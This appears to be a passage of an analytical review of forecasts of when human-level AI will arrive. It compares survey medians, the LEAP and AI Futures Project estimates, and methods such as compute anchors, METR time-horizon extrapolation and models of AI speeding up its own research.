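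The survey contains a smaller puzzle of the same kind. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That is three years after their forecast for HLMI, when machines are supposed to do every task better than people, including mathematics. Estimates of risk can be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of the odds of unlikely events.

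Neither 2047, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), nor 2116, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), can stand alone as the date AI researchers expected. There is some reason to prefer 2047 as a summary of their views in 2023. The researchers also estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they joined it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

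### Whether the disagreement is only about words

Rewording a question can move the median forecast by 69 years, so perhaps forecasters don't really disagree about AI at all. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the variance in public timelines "almost entirely" to people confusing different levels of capability. The Metaculus dates lend this some support, since dropping the word "weakly" from the question and making the tests harder added nearly six years.

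Researchers still disagree when they use the same definition. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected differing forecasts from prominent researchers who all meant roughly that AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, although FutureSearch admits that this definition was a bit of a stretch for some of them. On LEAP, where every panelist reads the same question, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total spread in their forecasts. Lifland and his co-authors, who wrote their definitions together, gave chances ranging from 35% to 65% that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

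AI researchers don't seem to think the dispute is only about definitions either. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, 56% said a moderate amount or a lot. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, although both groups had read the same definition.

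The AI Futures Project's and LEAP's forecasts also differ by more than their definitions can easily explain. TED-AI has to match top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile, so on skill alone LEAP's milestone should come first. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since its AGI must cover every desk occupation, go on sale and convince the panel. In January 2026, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was the start of 2035, and that spring the LEAP experts' median was 2050. The definitions could account for those 15 years only if AI took a very long time to cover the last few occupations and convince the panel.

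Some people expect AI to progress slowly through the last of these milestones, so their dates depend heavily on which definition they use. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that AI would take less than three years to go from automating all of a company's coding to far surpassing the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. SAR, TED-AI and probably LEAP's level of skill all lie between those points, so Lifland could switch from one to another and change the date by only a year or two. The median ESPAI respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession two years after HLMI, and 60% after 30 years. Someone with that view could give dates decades apart for milestones that Lifland expects close together.

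Settling on one definition would therefore remove some of the disagreement, but researchers would still differ on how quickly one milestone follows another. It would still be worth doing. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's terms, argues that definitions can affect which policies governments pursue and whether laws can be enforced. A law that took effect when "AGI" arrived would already be in force under Agüera y Arcas's definition, but under LEAP's it might not take effect until 2050.

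## How far apart the estimates are

Published estimates of the year by which AI has a 50% chance of being able to take over human work range from 2027 to 2164. They differ partly because forecasters define this kind of AI differently, and partly because they made their forecasts at different times. Many forecasters changed their estimates more than once between 2023 and the end of 2026.

Several figures in the table come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI. It covers a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters and a 2023 forecast by Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who have followed AI more closely than most. Both groups used Metaculus's definition of general AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the median forecast of participants in a survey about AI progress during 2025.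 The individual forecasts by Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, come from their November debate with Patel.

| Who made the forecast, and when | Milestone | Forecast | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | HLMI | 50% by 2061 | No major disruption to science |
| ESPAI, 2022 | HLMI | 50% by 2060 | No major disruption to science |
| ESPAI, 2022 | FAOL | 50% by 2164 | – |
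| Superforecasters, 2022 | Metaculus's general AI | 25% by about 2048 | – |
| ESPAI, 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| ESPAI, 2023 | FAOL | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | – |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Metaculus's general AI | About 28% by 2030 | – |
| Participants in the survey on 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 50% by 2030 | – |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | AGI, with no shared definition | Within five years | – |
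| Metaculus, February 2026 | Metaculus's general AI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | – |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | 80% before 2100. If so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | The years assume AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | 80% before 2100. If so, 50% by 2047 | The year assumes AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
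| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | – |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | – |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | – |

In December 2024, 1,580 researchers answered another round of AI Impacts' ESPAI. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the dates presumably moved earlier again. It doesn't include a median, so 2047 remains the most recent ESPAI figure we can compare with the other estimates.

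Some of these groups never published a median, but most gave or implied a year by which they saw a one in four chance of general intelligence. 80,000 Hours puts that year at about 2029 for Samotsvety and about 2032 for the researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023. Metaculus forecasters also say 2029. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply about 2042, and the 2022 superforecasters' year was about 2048.

The LEAP experts give later dates than the ESPAI researchers, which is odd because their milestone doesn't require robots and they answered more than two years later, after a period of rapid progress. One reason may be that LEAP's AGI has to go on sale and convince most of the panel. Another may be how the surveys combine answers. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probability curves, so a few people who are sure that AI will arrive very soon raise the average probability for early dates. The Forecasting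 Research Institute reports the median, which a few extreme answers barely affect. Adamczewski found that switching ESPAI from averages to medians changes the numbers a lot, but had very low confidence that it would be an improvement.

The heads of the main laboratories have given some of the earliest dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Murphy and colleagues put the laboratory leaders' range for human-level or superhuman AI at 2026 to 2029, and contrasted it with the views of the LEAP panel of experts. On average, the experts predicted that 28% of the panel would describe progress up to 2030 as "slow" and 23% as "rapid", the description closest to the leaders' claims.

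80,000 Hours thinks dismissing the leaders altogether would be a mistake. They benefit from excitement about AI and have been too optimistic in the past, but they see the next models first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Their lack of a shared definition of AGI is a harder problem. The first year of their range is almost over, and Brockman of OpenAI thinks AGI has arrived, but it clearly hasn't by LEAP's definition.

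### The LEAP experts' even-odds year

Because the LEAP experts' 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance, their even-odds year falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. It can be narrowed down. If F(t) is the chance that AGI has arrived by year t, given that it arrives before 2100, then

P(AGI by t) = 0.8 × F(t).

The left-hand side is 50% when F(t) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the median (2050) and the upper quartile (2065), so if the probability is spread evenly between those years, the date is the middle of 2057. If the probability thins out over time, as in a lognormal curve that starts in 2026 and passes through the same two points, the date is 2056.

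The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Their median date of 2047 assumes that AGI does arrive before 2100, so it implies only a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

The year by which the experts give AGI an even chance of arriving depends heavily on the 80% chance they give it of arriving this century. If they had said 90% and kept the same dates for the case where it does arrive this century, their even-odds year would be about 2053. At 60% it would be later than 2065, and below 50% there would be no even-odds year before 2100.

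This calculation is only a rough guide for a panel, because the 80% and the 2050 are the middle answers to separate questions and may come from different people. If one person had given both, the only source of error would be the shape of the curve. The table below shows two invented panels of three people who gave the same three probabilities and the same three years, but the probabilities and years are paired differently in each panel.

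| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | First panel: median year if it arrives | First panel: even-odds year | Second panel: median year if it arrives | Second panel: even-odds year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 100% | 2050 | 2050 | 2070 | 2070 |
| Emma | 80% | 2035 | About 2040 | 2050 | About 2057 |
| Farid | 40% | 2070 | None before 2100 | 2035 | None before 2100 |

Both panels have medians of 80% and 2050, so publishing only the medians would hide that the middle person's even-odds year is 2050 in the first panel and 2070 in the second. In a real panel, people who doubt that AGI will come this century probably also tend to give late dates, as in the first panel, which would make 2057 somewhat too late. The Forecasting Research Institute could settle this by calculating each panelist's even-odds year before taking the median.

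### Disagreement and personal doubt

In LEAP's first three rounds, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement and half from each expert's own doubt. To see how much disagreement that is, suppose two forecasters each have a curve with a standard deviation of 20 years, and their average dates are ten years apart. Each average is five years from the midpoint, so disagreement contributes 5² = 25 to the variance and personal doubt contributes 20² = 400. Even with a ten-year gap, doubt accounts for 94% of the total. For disagreement to account for half, their average dates would have to be 40 years apart.

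The LEAP experts do disagree on that scale about some questions. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI had discovered. A quarter of experts expected it to be more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Similarly, a quarter gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while a quarter gave it less than 30%. (The Navier–Stokes proof has since settled that one.)

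An expert's field is a weak predictor of their answer. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, few of them statistically significant. Most of the disagreement is therefore within these groups. The gap between experts and the public is larger. In spring 2026 the Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

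Disagreement can look much smaller when the people surveyed move in the same circles. In a February 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety agreed to share their answers, and half of their median dates for AGI fell between about 2032 and 2037. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the middle half of the median dates for full automation of tasks or occupations ran from around 2045 to after 2120. The surveys used different definitions and were more than two years apart, but the contrast is probably due mainly to who answered. If the safety specialists have read the same arguments and talked to one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

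Forecasters with similar medians can still be very uncertain, and quoting only the medians leaves that uncertainty out. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were only about four years apart. But Kokotajlo thought there was a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, so the middle 80% of his probability covered 168 years. Lifland's equivalent range was 2028 to 2165.

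John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, has described one source of this kind of doubt. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked him and two other researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Schulman replied that each new model amazes people, who think it is AGI, but after about a month it starts to feel dumb. He said it was hard to predict how many times this would happen again. Someone who agrees has to spread their probability over many years, since each further cycle adds to the wait. Patel thinks that extreme superintelligence could come soon, but he doesn't give a probability, so his view is compatible with almost every forecast made in November.

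Medians can also make two people seem further apart than they are. Suppose that if an intelligence explosion happened before 2029, full automation would follow almost at once. Erdil gives such an explosion about a 20% chance and has a median of 2040 for full automation. If x is the chance of full automation by 2040 without an early explosion, then

0.2 + 0.8 × x = 0.5, which gives x = 37.5%.

Someone who shared Erdil's views about a world without an early explosion, but gave the explosion a 51% chance instead of 20%, would have a median for full automation before 2029. The median would move by more than a decade because the extra 31 percentage points push the near-term probability just past one half. Kokotajlo, who gives the explosion more than 50%, and Erdil could therefore agree that they weren't very far apart, even though Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median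 for full automation is 2040.

### How the dates have moved

Many experts were already giving dates around the middle of the century long before chatbots were widely used. In the survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. These figures aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's because the two surveys used different wording.

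The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) hardly moved at first. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported 2059, compared with 2061 in 2016. (The organisers later cleaned the data and corrected the newer figure to 2060.) The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 37 in 2022, so respondents saw AI as roughly on schedule.

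Then, in the year after ChatGPT's release, the median fell by 13 years to 2047, and the median for FAOL fell by 48 years. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from more conferences in 2023, but this didn't seem to have much effect on the answers. The question format can't explain the fall either, because even the half of the 2023 sample given the format that produced later dates expected a shorter wait than the whole 2022 sample.

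Researchers' expectations for specific tasks changed far less. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, researchers expected 21 earlier than before and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. So most of the 13-year fall came from people who no longer thought human-level AI was very distant, rather than from a new view about what AI would do next.

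Metaculus forecasters changed their estimates even more. According to 80,000 Hours, they thought in 2020 that general AI was about 50 years away, and within four years they had cut this to about five years. Every group that 80,000 Hours reviewed had moved its dates earlier in recent years.

According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, led many people in late 2024 and early 2025 to expect AGI soon. Scepticism then grew during 2025, until in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting that an intelligence explosion was imminent. The article argues that AI itself became a little more useful every month throughout these swings.

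FutureSearch found the same pattern among prominent researchers who had published at least two precise forecasts of when AI could do most cognitive work. Between 2023 and 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier. FutureSearch's sample leaves out most famous figures in AI, because they rarely publish exact dates or revise them.

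Changes in the AI Futures Project's forecasts are the easiest to follow because the team publishes them so often. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI, which they treat as AGI, moved earlier by about a year and a half.

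| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress on the team, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, largely because of a report by the evaluator METR. Even the team's lowest estimate for TED-AI before 2028 was 35%. This was a big change for Lifland, whose even-odds date in April was still about seven years away.

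Erdil's dates seem to have moved earlier too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reported that he had publicly argued that AGI was several decades away. His current median estimate for full automation is 14 years away, though he may not have meant exactly the same milestone both times.

These revisions are large compared with the time left until the forecast dates. In January 2026 Lifland's median was nine years away, and it had moved by about four years in the previous nine months. Anyone who quotes a forecast without saying when it was made could easily misstate the forecaster's current estimate by several years.

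FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. If someone expects to move their date earlier next month, they have a reason to move it today. By that standard, the long run of revisions in the same direction up to 2025 suggests that people reacted too slowly to progress, and the reversals since then suggest that they reacted too strongly to the latest models. But the evidence itself can also favor one direction for a long time or change direction, so neither pattern proves that the forecasters made a mistake.

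### Forecasts older than November 2026

Several well-informed people moved their dates earlier in November 2026. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as the following year. Only the rows for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Erdil in the table date from that month. The LEAP survey had closed on 11 May, and the laboratory leaders' five-year forecast dated from April 2025 at the latest. By November, the Metaculus figures were nine months old and the ESPAI median was three years old.

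The newest dates come from the fewest people. Six people wrote the AI Futures Project's November forecast and Erdil's estimate comes from one person, while 1,714 researchers answered ESPAI's question about HLMI in 2023. The large surveys miss the latest evidence, and the forecasts that include it come from a handful of people, most of whom work together. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers much of the news that moved people towards early dates, including a jump in AI companies' revenue and a breakthrough in mathematics, but also gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

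The LEAP panel may not change its forecasts as quickly as the AI Futures Project did. The Forecasting Research Institute measured how much panelists' forecasts of AI's importance, on a ten-point scale, changed over nine months. Among those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more than that. The increases and decreases partly cancelled out, which keeps the panel's average fairly steady even when some members revise their views a lot.

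The 2023 ESPAI round gives some idea of how far a large group might move its estimates after a shock. Respondents' expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. If the LEAP experts now shortened their 31-year wait by the same proportion, their even-odds year would move from about 2057 to about 2046. That would be a dramatic revision for a large panel, but the date would still be nearly two decades later than the AI Futures Project's.

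## How forecasters arrive at a date, and why they disagree

Forecasters usually predict when human-level AI will arrive by picking something measurable, projecting its growth, and deciding how much growth the milestone requires. Different forecasters have measured the computation that goes into training a model, the length of the tasks that models can finish, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Others rely on the track record of past technology or on their own judgement. Two people can accept the same trend and still disagree by years, because the trend doesn't show how much growth is needed.

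### Computation as a yardstick

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. She started with the human brain, which by one common estimate does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a 30-year-old's brain has done about 10^24 calculations. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need about as many. Her highest estimate assumed that a developer would have to repeat the whole of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 calculations. Several estimates fell in between, for a brain-sized model that learned the way neural networks did at the time.

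Cotra weighted each estimate, then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, and how much companies would be willing to spend. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

The evolution estimate is 10^17 times the lifetime estimate. If the computation a developer can afford, after allowing for better algorithms, grew tenfold every two years, the two would give dates 34 years apart. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much weight each estimate gets, which is a matter of judgement. The lifetime estimate already looks too low, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took more than 10^24 calculations to train and didn't transform the economy. The method also assumes that computation is the main thing machines lack, but they may instead need an idea that nobody has had yet.

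In 2022 Cotra moved her median to around 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. She based her forecast of AI's software abilities in 2026 on the length of tasks that models can complete, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

### Extrapolating time horizons

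METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, whose results are easy to check, and time experts doing them. AI models then attempt the same tasks. They succeed less often on longer ones, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours. The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates to see how long the horizon takes to double.

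The horizon's doubling time has been shrinking. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that it had fallen to about 110 days (3.6 months). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

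To extrapolate from 27 hours to a longer horizon H, count the doublings and multiply by the doubling time d:

months needed = d × log₂(H / 27).

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 3.6 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months, about September 2027 | 18 months, about June 2028 |
| A work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, about October 2028 | 43 months, about July 2030 |

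Using METR's older estimate of the doubling time, seven months, would roughly double every wait in the table. An error in the starting point matters less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or a shift of about four months in the dates at the current pace. A more serious but untested possibility is that METR's stronger experts did the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

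Long tasks are also hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra notes. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval covers 13 months of progress. The November tasks are longer, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says most of their human completion times are estimates.

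*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Doing the same for tasks that take a work year would require 100 years of expert labour. If the trend in AI continues, METR will soon have no practical way to confirm it.

### What a doubling means

*General capability and capabilities generally* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. Time horizons have this problem too, even though they are measured in hours, because an hour of human work is not a fixed amount of difficulty for a machine. Going from one hour to two may therefore not be the same size of improvement as going from 100 hours to 200.

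Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. The uneven difficulty casts some doubt on the older part of the trend, when horizons were passing through that range, and less on progress since March 2025.

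Future doublings could get easier. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, so AI might need few new skills to get from one to the other. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, a work-year horizon would arrive in 17 months instead of 22. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months in total. This small change to the assumed curve would therefore turn an ordinary trend into a forecast that the horizon becomes infinite, implying unlimited ability, in November 2029.

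The trend could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. The reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. METR's November figures showed no sign of this slowdown, but the forecast runs through 2027.

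Even a perfect forecast of the horizon wouldn't give a date for general intelligence unless forecasters also decided how long a horizon is enough. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo thought AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at three-year tasks before it could replace a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that by April he had lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At their estimated doubling time of about four months, this change moved his forecast for the milestone six months earlier.

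### METR's tests of judgement

Some of METR's November tasks have no answer that a computer can check. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already included conceptual arguments in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5, alongside a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget.

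The models are getting better at such tasks. METR rated the newest ones, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. None of the designs was useful, though, so the bar can't have been very high. On coding and optimisation tasks, however, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested.

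There are too few judgement tasks to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects this to remain difficult. We therefore can't use a 27-hour horizon on checkable work to predict when AI will become good at deciding what work to do. Forecasters who think judgement will improve along with coding can use the dates in the table roughly as they stand, but those who think it is a separate problem have no trend to extrapolate.

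### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

In feedback models, AI can change the pace of progress, which the other methods treat as set by people. Better AI can do more research with the same computers, and that research produces better AI.

Suppose a company has a fixed number of computers, and let S stand for how much research its AI can do on them. The growth rate of S is roughly

g = k × S^(λ − β).

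The constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly research speeds up with more AI labour, and β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ is greater than β, progress accelerates because the extra labour more than makes up for the harder problems. If λ is smaller, AI still helps, but each doubling of S takes longer than the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and β is 0.5. With λ at 0.8, the next three doublings take 4.9, 4.0 and 3.2 months, and S is a thousand times larger after 28 months. If research instead depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and that computing power isn't growing, λ halves to 0.4. The next three doublings then take 6.4, 6.9 and 7.4 months, and the thousandfold improvement takes seven years. These numbers are invented, but the crucial question for real companies is also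 whether λ is above or below β, and nobody has measured either precisely.

The AI Futures Project's model applies this loop to a leading AI company. It tracks "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better software. As effective compute grows, AI first becomes better at writing code and then at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the modellers call research taste. Both skills speed up software progress, which raises effective compute again. The first major milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give it up.

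The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder takes. The first version estimated this from time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that this method has "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 they added two alternatives, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

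Their favourite measure is uplift, and a simplified calculation with it needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026 and would be about 20 with an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the calculation uses uplift minus 1, which Kokotajlo thought was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to about 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

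The table shows how the date changes with other inputs, keeping 20 as the target.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The date therefore moves by more than two and a half years depending on the estimate of how much AI helps programmers today, although one might expect this to be the easiest of the three numbers to find out. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 are the ends of a range from a METR study. METR thinks these are too low because taking part meant working without AI on some tasks, so programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to join.

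The doubling time is just as uncertain. Anthropic's surveys implied about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and another researcher, who felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, and they take this as somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more convincing if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. Lifland and colleagues also changed the model so that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast acceleration less likely.

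The three authors share a model, but their August medians for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland). They moved their forecasts earlier again in November, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Base rates and judgement

A forecaster who distrusts all these models can ask how often such things happen. The simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen for the first time after many failures. If it has failed to happen in n attempts, the chance that it will happen at least once in the next m is

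m / (n + m + 1).

Researchers founded the field of AI at a conference in 1956, so by 2026 they had gone 70 years without producing general intelligence by the stricter definitions. If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%, and the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until 2097.

But a year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than one in 1956, so we could instead count each unit of research effort as an attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that the next five years will bring as much effort as all the years so far. The rule then gives AGI about an even chance by 2031. The same rule and history have given dates 66 years apart, because the rule doesn't define an attempt. Base rates are still a useful check on anyone nearly certain of a date, since many confident researchers have been wrong since 1956.

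Surveys such as ESPAI and LEAP collect judgements without requiring any particular method. Their respondents can consider things that no forecasting model includes, such as a war or a change of fashion in research, but it is hard to tell what their answers are based on. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in LEAP's fourth round predicted AI would reach 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, and that an AI model reached that score before FRI had published the results.

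Modellers rely on judgement too, as Kokotajlo's inputs show. He and his colleagues also give some weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated research soon. They reason that if nobody at these companies thought software engineering could be automated by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do think so is some evidence for it.

### Whether measured tasks resemble real work

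Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. For the same models, estimates based on METR's chart gave 80% horizons 33 times as long as those based on records from OpenAI and 41 times as long as those based on records from Google. Naam's 80% horizons for real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to Faisal.

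OpenAI's figures can also support a more optimistic reading. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated research tasks that agents finished without help. The last two rows of the table below come from drawing a curve like METR's through each month's success rates, treating all tasks in a group as taking the same time (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
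|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take people 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take people 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon is only a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, but it doubled about every five months. At that pace, it would reach a work month in about two and a half years. The 80% horizon hardly grew, and at its pace would take 14 years to reach a work month. Agents became much better at tasks they previously couldn't do, but not much more reliable at short ones. An optimist and a pessimist could extrapolate from these four success rates to dates more than a decade apart.

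Neither extrapolation is reliable, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which jobs to give agents, which would make the agents look better than they are. They may also have started giving agents harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement.

Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks, perhaps because the idea behind them was wrong, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to score 80%. This could explain why the 80% horizon is so short and grows so slowly. Another objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision,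 and Claude itself gave some of the ratings.

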